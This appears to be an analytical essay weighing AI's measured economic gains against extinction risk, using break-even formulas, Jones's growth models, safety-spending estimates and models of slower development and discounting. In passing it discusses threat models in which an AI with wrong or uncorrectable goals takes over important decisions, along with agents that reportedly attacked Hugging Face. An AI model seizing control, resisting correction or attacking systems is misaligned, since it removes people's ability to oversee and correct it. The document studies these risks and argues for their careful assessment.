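The exponent −3 follows from an elasticity of 0.25. If code *A* and human work *H* both start at 1, output *Y* is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an infinite amount would add almost nothing more, because the human work has not changed. The full model has several such stages, so the losses add up.

New apps have appeared faster in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit. In a consulting survey described below, nearly a third of respondents' organisations had built something with AI coding tools instead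 of buying it.

### Company profits and national statistics

Outside programming too, people describe AI as more useful than the results suggest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, surveyed 1,719 people at organisations of all sizes in May and June. Of these, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That 37% is about the same as a year earlier, even though nearly nine in ten organisations now use AI regularly. About 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant.

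These are managers' impressions, and the 37% could miss progress, because a company whose gain from AI grew from 1% of profit to 4% would count the same in both years. Competition may also force companies to pass the gain on to customers through lower prices, which would benefit society without showing up in profits. Still, if AI were already transforming most companies, more than 37% would probably have noticed some profit from it.

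American productivity has grown faster than usual, though AI may not be the reason. According to the latest official figures, reported in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year before. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. If AI caused all of this 0.7-point difference and the difference lasted, the gain over ten years would be about 7%, the same as Aghion and Bunel's median.

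The timing does not fit, however, because the faster growth began almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), an article in the Polish financial daily Parkiet, gives revised productivity growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so growth slowed during the two years in which AI improved most. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment for each worker, so it can rise without any change in TFP, the measure Acemoglu estimated.

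The statistics could not confirm or refute Acemoglu's estimate. Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Produktivität wächst im 3Q viel stärker als erwartet* (2026) reports that the government had revised second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1%, a routine correction ten times as large as the yearly effect he predicts. An effect as large as the one Amodei predicts would be unmistakable in the statistics, but there is no sign of one so far.

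### Benefits that output misses

GDP measures what people pay for, which leaves out some of the things they care about most. If AI helps doctors treat diabetes better, patients live longer and suffer less, but GDP captures little beyond the cost of the treatment and perhaps some extra years of work. The Oxford columnist expects longer lives to be among AI's earliest benefits, but lists them as a drag on growth because an older population needs more care. He may well be right about GDP, but a cure for heart disease would be worth having even if it slowed growth, so a comparison of AI's benefits with its risks has to count health separately from income.

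The benefits to science are also hard to measure in GDP. In 2022 Google DeepMind made the predicted shapes of more than 200 million proteins free to anyone. Biologists can now look up in minutes what once took months or years of laboratory work, but a free database adds nothing to GDP directly. A mathematical proof may take fifty years to earn any money, or may never earn any. Occasionally the return is quick. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers in fewer steps than the best general method, which dated from 1969. The company also used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in its data centres and recovered about 0.7% of its computing capacity.

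Asking people what they would give up to keep AI can capture some of the benefit that GDP misses. The typical worker in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because nobody had to pay, an AI estimated the salaries, and some people named more than they earned. The respondents were also keen users of AI, so the figure is a poor guide to how much the public values it.

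Counting these benefits makes present AI look better than the 0.66% figure implies, perhaps much better. It does not necessarily strengthen the case for superintelligence, because the protein database came from a specialised system that has no plans and cannot act in the world. People could have more such systems without building the kind of AI Hubinger fears. It is much less clear whether specialised tools could also cure cancer or dementia. Medical research involves choosing questions, running experiments and coping with surprises, so a system that did all of it would have to be general and fairly independent. The number of lives that faster research would save is central to arguments about what would be lost by waiting.

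### Matching the benefit to the risk

A fair comparison weighs the risk of a system against the benefits of that same system. In the table, "weak AI" means current systems and modest improvements on them, and "strong AI" means superintelligence.

| | Benefit | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | About 0.7% to 7% more output after ten years, plus some gains in health and science | Low, according to Hubinger |
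| Strong AI | Possibly growth of 10% or more a year and much faster medical research; no direct evidence | Above 10% within a decade according to Hubinger; below 0.01% according to LeCun |

Comparing a 0.66% gain with a 10% risk weighs the benefit of weak AI against the risk of strong AI. Defenders of AI can make the reverse mistake by using the risk or benefit of weak AI to defend strong AI. For example, a developer might answer worries about superintelligence by pointing out that today's models are safe or that coding assistants are popular.

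Acemoglu's estimate does not show that strong AI's benefits would be modest too. A system that could outwit every government and army could probably also run companies and laboratories better than people do. But AI could become dangerous some years before it made anyone much richer, because releasing an engineered disease takes far less material and time than building houses for a billion people or testing a new drug. If so, only people who survived the dangerous period would receive the benefits.

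The comparison should also use the risk and the benefit of the same decision. Suppose output in ten years would be 5% higher with weak AI than with no AI, and 100% higher with strong AI. A government deciding whether to allow strong AI should count a benefit of 95 percentage points, since it would get the first 5 anyway. It should weigh that benefit against the extra risk from strong AI, not the total risk from all AI. Banning all AI would give up the first 5 points as well.

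Weak and strong AI are hard to separate in practice. Sales of coding assistants pay for research on stronger systems, and Anthropic uses its current models to develop new ones. A company's decision to sell weak AI may therefore bring strong AI closer, in which case some of strong AI's risk should be counted against weak AI. How much depends on whether anything would stop the company when the danger rose. A reliable limit on capability would let society use weak AI at its own low risk. Without such a limit, society may not be able to choose weak AI alone.

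The studies of programmers suggest another reason the benefits and the risk tend to rise together. AI's gains are modest partly because humans still check the work and decide what to do with it. Companies can get more from AI by removing the humans, as the company that He and colleagues studied had begun to do with code review. But the humans who slow the work down can also notice if something is wrong. A system that needed no checking would not face the limit in Demirer and colleagues' model, but people would have to trust its goals completely. Some of the largest economic gains would therefore come from giving up control, which is what Carlsmith and Hubinger worry about.

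#### Newport's claim about the dangerous agents

Newport thinks developers could avoid this dilemma, because the dangerous systems are a narrow class that hardly anybody pays for. He means agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, which have hacking tools and no safeguards and can run for days without supervision. Most of what people like doing with language models doesn't require such agents. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on them today with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue".

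If he is right, those agents add almost nothing to the benefits of other AI, and only that addition should be weighed against their risk. Even a very small risk of disaster, far below Hubinger's 10%, would then be reason enough not to build them. This would be true even if AI's total benefits were enormous, because society would keep nearly all of them without those agents.

Newport is probably right about agents with hacking tools and no safeguards, which developers mostly use in their own tests. Finding weaknesses in software before criminals do has some value, but it is a small part of the business. The data on programmers also partly support him. In Demirer and colleagues' results, autocomplete and agents that work alongside a programmer account for a 140% rise in commits, and adding agents that work alone brings the rise only to 180%.

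His other two features, long running times and little supervision, are harder to give up because customers want agents that finish a job without constant help. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents at large companies said they were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on one coding agent rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. Most of those agents are nothing like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but developers' revenue projections surely assume that agents will become more independent. Revenue is also a poor measure of what society would lose, since nobody's projections include a cure for dementia that is fifteen years away.

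Newport also guessed that Hubinger was talking about the hacking agents, but Hubinger was worried about superintelligence. Dropping the hacking agents would do little to reduce that risk, because the systems that might lead to superintelligence are AI systems that do research and programming. Developers expect to earn the most from these same systems. Their extra benefit could be very large, and Newport's argument from lost revenue does not apply to them.

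## How much risk a given gain could justify

Even enormous benefits from superintelligence might not be worth a 10% chance that everyone dies. Comparing the two requires a common unit. Governments use one when they write health and safety rules, to decide how much to spend on lowering people's risk of death. The same method gives a break-even risk for any rise in income, although nobody designed it for a disaster that kills everyone.

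### The break-even formula

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American government agencies use a figure of roughly $10 million. It reflects what people would pay to avoid a small risk, so it doesn't imply that any of them would agree to die for $10 million.

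Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, turns this into a yearly figure in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. A 40-year-old American might live another 40 years, so $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth about six years of consumption. The ratio of the two is *v*.

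The calculation also needs a rule for how much better off extra income makes people. A common choice is logarithmic utility, where "utility" is economists' word for well-being. Doubling someone's income then adds the same amount of utility whether they start at $20,000 or $40,000. If being dead has a utility of 0 and a year of life at today's income has a utility of *v*, then a year at an income higher by a fraction *g* has a utility of *v* + ln(1 + *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

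Now imagine a technology that permanently raises everyone's income by *g* but has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once. Expected utility with the technology is (1 − *p*) × (*v* + ln(1 + *g*)), and without it is *v*. The two are equal when

*p* = ln(1 + *g*) / (*v* + ln(1 + *g*))

This is the break-even risk. It doesn't depend on population size or the discount rate, because each multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same amount. These factors do matter if the extra income arrives gradually, or if the technology changes how long people live.

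The figures below are calculated from the formula with *v* at 6 and are not published estimates. Acemoglu's 0.66% gain in productivity, treated as an equal rise in income, would justify an extinction risk of at most 0.11%, or about one in 900. This break-even risk is 0.17% for a 1% rise in income, about 10% for a doubling, and about 28% for a tenfold rise. For small gains, it is roughly the gain divided by six.

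The formula also gives the permanent rise in income needed to justify a given risk of extinction. A 1% risk would require a rise of about 6%, and a 10% risk would require a rise of 95%. A 25% risk would require incomes more than seven times as high, and a 50% risk about 400 times as high.

The critics are therefore right that a slightly more productive economy could not justify a 10% risk. Acemoglu's gain could justify a risk of only about one in 900, a ninetieth of that. Weak AI, the source of that gain, passes the test if its own extinction risk is lower. Strong AI could justify a larger risk. Ten years of growth at 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, would leave people about 2.1 times as rich as ten years at 2%. If that advantage lasted, it would justify a risk of about 11%, ignoring the wait for it. Hubinger's estimate was "more than 10%", so even on Amodei's forecast the gamble would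 be borderline.

These results depend on *v*, and economists do not agree on its value. In a later paper, Jones uses the same $10 million but a newer consumption figure of $56,000, which makes *v* about 4.5. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) effectively sets it at 2, following the moral assumptions of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. To justify a 10% risk, income would then have to rise by 65% if *v* is 4.5, or by 25% if it is 2, instead of 95%. Even if *v* is 2, Acemoglu's gain would justify a risk of only 0.33%, so small gains still justify only small risks.

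### How quickly extra money loses its value

Logarithmic utility makes a rise from $1 million to $2 million a year as valuable as a rise from $40,000 to $80,000. Many people would think the millionaire's raise is worth less than that. Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to measure how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. At 1, the logarithmic case, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. At 2, they value it a quarter as much, and at 3 an eighth as much. It is called risk aversion because a person for whom extra money quickly loses its value has more to lose from a fair bet than to gain.

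With a risk aversion of 2, and *v* still at 6, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is income as a multiple of today's. Utility is 6 at today's income and approaches 7 as income rises, so even unlimited income would justify at most a 1-in-7 chance of losing everything. In general, for a risk aversion *γ* above 1, the largest risk that unlimited income can justify is 1 / (1 + (*γ* − 1)*v*).

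The table applies the same arithmetic to a range of gains.

| Permanent rise in income | Break-even risk, risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 7% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Doubled | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

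Risk aversion barely affects the acceptable risk for the gains that economists expect from weak AI, but it is decisive for the gains that developers expect from strong AI. To justify a 10% risk of extinction, income would have to roughly double if risk aversion is 1 and triple if it is 2. If it is 3, no income is high enough.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) say that most estimates of individuals' risk aversion are above 1, and they prefer 1.5. That value would cap the break-even risk at 25% and put it at about 9% for doubled income. But the estimates come from choices involving ordinary amounts of money. Nobody has seen how a whole society values being ten times as rich, so the lower rows of the table extrapolate far beyond the evidence.

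The break-even risk also depends on who gets the extra income. Suppose everyone starts with the same income and average income doubles, but half the population gets all of the increase. With logarithmic utility, the break-even risk falls from 10.4% to 8.4%. If 1% of people get the whole increase, it falls to 0.8%, because each of them becomes about a hundred times as rich and most of that money adds little to their welfare. A forecast of fast growth therefore can't justify a large risk unless the forecaster also expects the gains to be widely shared.

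### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones asked when society should keep using AI and when it should stop. In his simpler model, people choose how many years to run an AI that raises their incomes by 10% a year but might kill everyone. Incomes don't grow without the AI. He tried yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, which he called "completely made up".

Running the AI for another year is worth the risk as long as *v* times that year's risk is less than that year's growth. If *v* starts at 6 and growth is 10% a year, a yearly risk of 2% gives a product of 12%, which is more than growth, so people should never switch the AI on. At a risk of 1%, the product is 6%, so they should. But *v* rises as people get richer, because their lives get better and they have less use for extra money. They should stop when *v* reaches 10, because the product then equals growth.

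With logarithmic utility, *v* rises so slowly that this takes 40 years. By then people are 55 times as rich and have faced a total extinction risk of about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

Under logarithmic utility, the best choice is 40 years of AI if the yearly risk is 1% and none if it is 2%. This is awkward because nobody can tell those two risks apart. The cutoff is 1.67% a year, or 1.33% if the gain from AI excludes the 2% growth that people would probably have had without it. A yearly risk of 1.33% adds up to about 12% over ten years. Hubinger's lower bound is just under 12%, and because he said "more than", his real estimate could easily be above it.

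#### The one-off choice

In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI and faces the whole extinction risk immediately. If people survive, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year for good. He also considers a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once. Finally, he supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

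| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If AI only makes people richer, and risk aversion is 2 or 3, society should accept no more than a few per cent risk of extinction. In Jones's model, infinite consumption justifies a 7.1% risk, half the 14.3% from the simple formula, because the simple formula assumes that incomes would not grow without AI. Jones's model assumes they would grow by 2% a year, so people would get most of the possible benefit of higher consumption anyway. Hubinger's 10% is well above every cut-off in the model for greater wealth alone at these levels of risk aversion.

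Logarithmic utility implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones found this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason not to rely on the logarithmic column for very large gains.

Longer lives justify far more risk than extra money does, because an extra year of life keeps its value as people get richer, while an extra dollar is worth less. At a risk aversion of 2, halving the death rate raises the cut-off for acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29.0%. Jones's formula gives about 26% with the lower death rate and no extra growth, so nearly all of the 29% comes from living longer.

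A person with 40 years left to live who could gain ten more should accept up to a 20% risk of immediate death, since 80% of 50 years is 40 years. One extra year would justify a risk of up to 2.4%. With logarithmic utility, the extra year is worth as much as a permanent 16% rise in income. This arithmetic ignores discounting and assumes that the extra years are as good as the others.

Any defense of a 10% risk therefore has to be based on medical gains rather than productivity. But Jones
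 treated a doubling of life expectancy from AI as a hypothetical, not a prediction. Nobody has direct evidence that AI would achieve it, and curing several major diseases might still add far fewer than 100 years.

Part of the effect also comes from people not yet born. Jones adds up the well-being of everyone alive in each future year, giving later years less weight. He keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate produces a larger population. When he gives the future more weight, the cut-off for infinite consumption at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives, but rises from 30% to 91% with them.

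#### Rich and poor people

Jones notes that poor people have more reason to accept the risk than rich people, because extra money does more for them. With logarithmic utility, someone who consumes a fiftieth of the American average has a *v* of about 2.1. Doubling their income would justify a risk of about 25%, compared with 10% for the average American.

His other utility functions break down at low incomes. With a risk aversion of 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, which is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. This implies that they would be better off dead, but many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. The function therefore describes Americans near the average, not humanity as a whole. Since extinction would kill everyone, this makes the exact cut-offs less reliable.

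### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A risk can be small enough to accept and still be worth paying to reduce. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that somebody will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it safer.

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but the response shows that people will pay a lot to avoid deaths. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person.

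How much to spend on safety depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The model counts only people alive today, and its best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

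Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the uncertain numbers and including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. The best level was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. When the simulations included risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

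The high percentages fail a simple check. In the main case, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American, but it would cost each of them about $85,000. Even the first dollar, which reduces risk the most, would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Optimal spending in the model should therefore be zero, but the reported result is 15.8% of GDP.

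The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. People give up part of their income for ten years, but the equations count only one year of the loss. If all ten years are counted, the extinction risk would have to be 10%, not 1%, for 15.8% of GDP to be the best amount to spend. Spending nothing would also be best in many more of the simulations. So Jones's main figure suits someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate, but it is much too high for someone who accepts a 1% risk and Jones's assumptions about how much spending reduces that risk.

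Jones's more modest claim, that 1% of GDP is worth spending, could still be right. Over ten years it would cost each American about $8,600. At $10 million a life, this is worth paying if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by about 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.91%. Jones had no data on whether safety research could do that. His assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk may be far too pessimistic, since American GDP is more than $30 trillion a year and safety research now costs a tiny fraction of that.

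The philosophers Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general, including nuclear wars and pandemics. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on prevention, even without considering the interests of future generations.

### A much stricter estimate

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Growiec and Prettner ask how large an extinction risk a government acting for everyone's good should accept. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, risk aversion is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. They conclude that society should develop such an AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, it would have to be at least 196 years away to justify developing the AI.

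That is surprisingly strict, given that they assume faster growth than Jones and risk aversion below 2. With logarithmic utility, their cut-off is 45%, so their approach does not always produce a strict limit.

The difference comes mainly from how they value a life. They set utility at zero for someone at the minimum income needed to survive, rather than using the value of a statistical life. Their published cut-offs imply that they put today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum. One would get that number by measuring consumption in dollars a year and assuming that a person can survive on one dollar a year.

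On this scale, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption instead of six, and people today already have more than 99% of the utility they could ever have, so hardly any risk is worth taking to make them richer. Changing only *v*, to 6, raises the cut-off from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak support for the view that society should tolerate almost no risk.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with logarithmic utility, society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They add that it should give up at least 10% even at LeCun's low estimate, which they model as a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance fifty years later. LeCun's stated figure is below 0.01%. Using 0.01% for both chances lowers the amount in their main case from 25% of consumption to about 0.3%.

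### Whether the value of a life extends to everyone's death

An objection to all of these calculations is that they start from small risks to individuals. People who take slightly more dangerous work for slightly higher pay show how they value a risk of perhaps one in 10,000. A 10% risk is a thousand times as large, and nobody has any data on what people would accept for it.

The formula allows for some of this difference. With logarithmic utility, someone facing a 10% risk of death would permanently give up 45% of their income to remove it, but someone asked to accept a new 10% risk would want 95% more income. At a 1% risk, both amounts are about 6%. The formula therefore doesn't treat a large risk as a thousand small ones added together, but the shape of the curve at high risks is still an assumption.

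Everyone dying at once may also be worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because in both cases each person has a 10% chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people disagree. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could raise the orphans, preserve knowledge and eventually recover. People who pay for a safer car are not paying to protect humanity's ability to recover.

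Growiec and Prettner give a related argument from evolution. A person who dies taking a risk may leave children or other relatives behind, but no relatives remain if the whole species dies. Evolution should therefore have made humans more cautious about risks to the whole species than about individual ones, although this argument does not measure how much more cautious they are.

Raising *v* can account for these losses. If extinction is twice as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, doubled income would justify a risk of 5.5% instead of 10.4%. If it is ten times as bad, doubled income would justify a risk of only 1.1%. The break-even risks in the first table are therefore best read as upper limits if one thinks humanity's survival matters beyond the lives of the people now alive.

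The main case in Jones's spending paper counts only people alive today, as critics sometimes say of his work, but *The A.I. Dilemma* also includes people born later. The spending paper also tries counting one future generation as large as the present population, which raises the recommended spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Both figures have the problem with units, but the comparison still shows that the recommendation depends heavily on which people are counted.

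Income and survival also leave out much of what makes a life good, an objection raised in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). If AI doubled everyone's income but left most people without useful work or any say in how society ran, the formula would still count the whole gain. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Someone who shares this objection can use a lower *p* without changing the break-even risk.

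### Options between stopping and full speed

The formula compares taking a gamble with refusing it, but society can also lower the risk first. Jones says it may be best to delay using AI until further work can no longer lower the risk, and only then apply his cut-offs. Even a risk below the break-even level is a bad one to take if a short delay would remove most of it.

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, extends the model by letting society pause before using AI. In August 2025, its author corrected an error in the code and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in 2024 that society may do best to adopt a powerful technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and the people who adopt it do not bear all of them.

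*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a slower path in more detail. In the model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. A regulator promises that the monthly chance of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and, to keep a rival from catching up, that development will finish no more than a year late. Catastrophe here means permanently losing control of AI, which people might survive.

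Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming the top human experts at nearly all mental work, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company used all its computing power for this research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months. Development may take up to 30 months, which is enough time only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

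His solution is for the company to work only on safety at first, then carry out the development it would have done at full speed. The delay is less of a sacrifice than it sounds because the company's computing power doubles every six months. After a year's delay, it has four times as much, so it can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use much of the rest for more safety research.

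If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to guarantee both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers needs only seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and they lose 4.1%.

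These numbers are no more reliable than the judgements behind them, and Gan says that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. But the scenario includes a choice of speed, which a yes-or-no comparison can miss. A defender of full speed would have to show that getting AI's benefits a year or so earlier was worth most of that extra risk, which is much harder than showing that the benefits are large. Even on the slower path, if losing control were as bad as extinction, justifying an 8% risk would require incomes to rise permanently by almost 70% with logarithmic utility, and to slightly more than double with a risk aversion of 2.

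## Future generations and the cost of waiting

If a slower path leads to the same technology, the people who take it lose some years of AI's benefits and keep the rest. How much risk they should run to avoid losing those years depends on whose interests count.

Suppose AI could double everyone's income either today or in ten years. With logarithmic utility and a year of life worth six years of consumption, someone with 40 years left should accept an extinction risk of up to 2.6% to get the higher income ten years sooner. If humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years at its present size, and every generation counts equally, the acceptable risk falls to about 0.01%. The benefit of getting the income sooner is the same, but extinction would eliminate 10,000 years of human life instead of 40.

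Counting future people changes the decision less if society has to take a benefit now or never. They would share both the benefit and the risk, so population size cancels out of the break-even formula. Their interests count most against risks that a delay could remove.

### Why safety matters more than speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument on a much larger scale in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He wrote that with very advanced technology, the part of the universe humans can reach could support a vast number of happy lives. Every year before people settle it, those lives go unlived. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being, whenever it occurs, should regard this as an enormous loss.

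Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should maximise the chance that people eventually settle the universe, rather than develop technology as fast as possible, because a year's delay loses only one year of that future while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion equally good years, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it lowered extinction risk by more than one in a billion. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting ten million years.

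No economic gain forecast in this debate comes close to offsetting the loss of future generations. Even if Amodei is right about growth of 10% a year, a delay would mostly mean that people become rich somewhat later.

Some people reject the argument because they think a person who is never born loses nothing. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations harms no one. Others doubt that humans will ever settle other planets. That doubt matters less, because the argument also holds for a much smaller future. Even if humanity has only 10,000 good years left on Earth, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers extinction risk by more than 0.01 percentage points.

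### What discounting does

Economists usually give future welfare less weight than present welfare. At a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare in 100 years counts about 5% as much as welfare today, and welfare in 200 years counts about 0.3% as much.

Not every reason for discounting the future applies here. Extra money may do less for future people because they will be richer, but the utility function already accounts for that. Humanity might die out from some other cause first, which justifies a discount rate equal to the yearly chance of that happening. The remaining reason is pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it happens later. Many people treat their own future this way. When a government does it, a death in 2126 counts for a twentieth of a death in 2026, although the person who dies loses just as much.

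Growiec and Prettner show how much depends on this choice. They consider an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, and describe two ways it could lead to disaster. In the first, the AI has the wrong goals and takes over the world's important decisions. In the second, its goals are good at first, but nobody can correct them when circumstances change. If the AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and each later step towards disaster also has a 50% chance, the total probability of disaster is 19%.

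In the second route, extinction could come long after the takeover. For example, an AI might maximise most of what people consume but give no weight to fresh water. It might then do no harm until it found a way to stop providing fresh water. Pollution from very fast growth might also build up unnoticed, or the AI might stop working and leave people dependent on machines they could not run.

Growiec and Prettner's limits of 0.28% and 196 years are based on a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5. The table also shows what a planner acting for everyone's good would accept under other assumptions, if AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The first two columns of results show the minimum number of years between takeover and extinction for the AI to be worth building, if extinction is certain. The last two show the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction.

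| Discount rate | Years until certain extinction, logarithmic utility | Years, risk aversion 1.5 | Immediate risk, logarithmic utility | Immediate risk, risk aversion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 118 | 34% | 0.28% |
| 3% | 42 | 196 | 45% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 85 | 613 | 69% | 0.22% |
| 0.2% | 267 | 3,567 | 88% | 0.08% |

Without discounting, the planner would never accept certain extinction, however distant, because only an endless future has infinite value. With a 3% discount rate and logarithmic utility, the planner would accept everyone's death 42 years after the takeover, when people would be about 300,000 times as rich as today. In Growiec and Prettner's least cautious case, the planner would accept extinction after 13 years of very fast growth.

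This is a better argument against discounting than for the gamble. At a 3% discount rate, all the centuries after year 42 together get only about 28% of the total weight, so a planner will give them up for enough money. A child born 30 years after the takeover would die at twelve. The bargain looks acceptable only because discounting gives so little weight to the years that child and everyone else would lose.

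With higher risk aversion, the planner would still accept certain extinction in exchange for faster growth, but the date moves to 196 years from now. This is equivalent to the 0.28% limit on the chance of extinction now, because faster growth is worth 0.28% of total welfare in this version of the model and, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 has 0.28% of the total weight. Both figures also depend on the very high value of life that Growiec and Prettner assume. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the date moves from 196 years to about 63, within the lifetimes of many children now alive.

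The possibility that humanity dies out from causes other than AI justifies only a very low discount rate. Growiec and Prettner think natural dangers alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years. Nuclear and biological weapons might cut this by a factor of 10 or 100. Even a few thousand years would justify a rate of only a few hundredths of one per cent.

A lower discount rate can also make the planner less cautious. With logarithmic utility, cutting the rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable immediate risk from 34% to 88%, because a patient planner cares more about the distant centuries in which survivors would be extremely rich. But in this model the planner must either build a risky AI now or never build one, and growth of 30% a year continues forever. A planner that patient would wait if waiting could make the AI safer.

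### How many deaths a delay costs

The argument against waiting is that people die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets aside the unborn people who were the main concern of his earlier paper and considers only the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 of them die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He points out that everyone alive today will still die if nobody builds superintelligence.

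A simple calculation, not a published estimate, shows how strong this argument is. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of those alive. If superintelligence would end all these deaths at once, which is an extreme assumption, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people. For people now alive, the delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

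Delaying AI by a year is justified only if the time is used to make it safer. If the risk is 10%, Hubinger's lower bound, a year of safety work would have to remove about one-thirteenth of the danger to justify the delay. Gan's slower path would easily do this, since it removes most of the danger with a delay of at most a year.

The threshold falls quickly under less extreme assumptions.

| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
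|---|---|
| AI would prevent all deaths | 0.75 percentage points |
| AI would prevent a third of deaths | 0.25 |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.075 |
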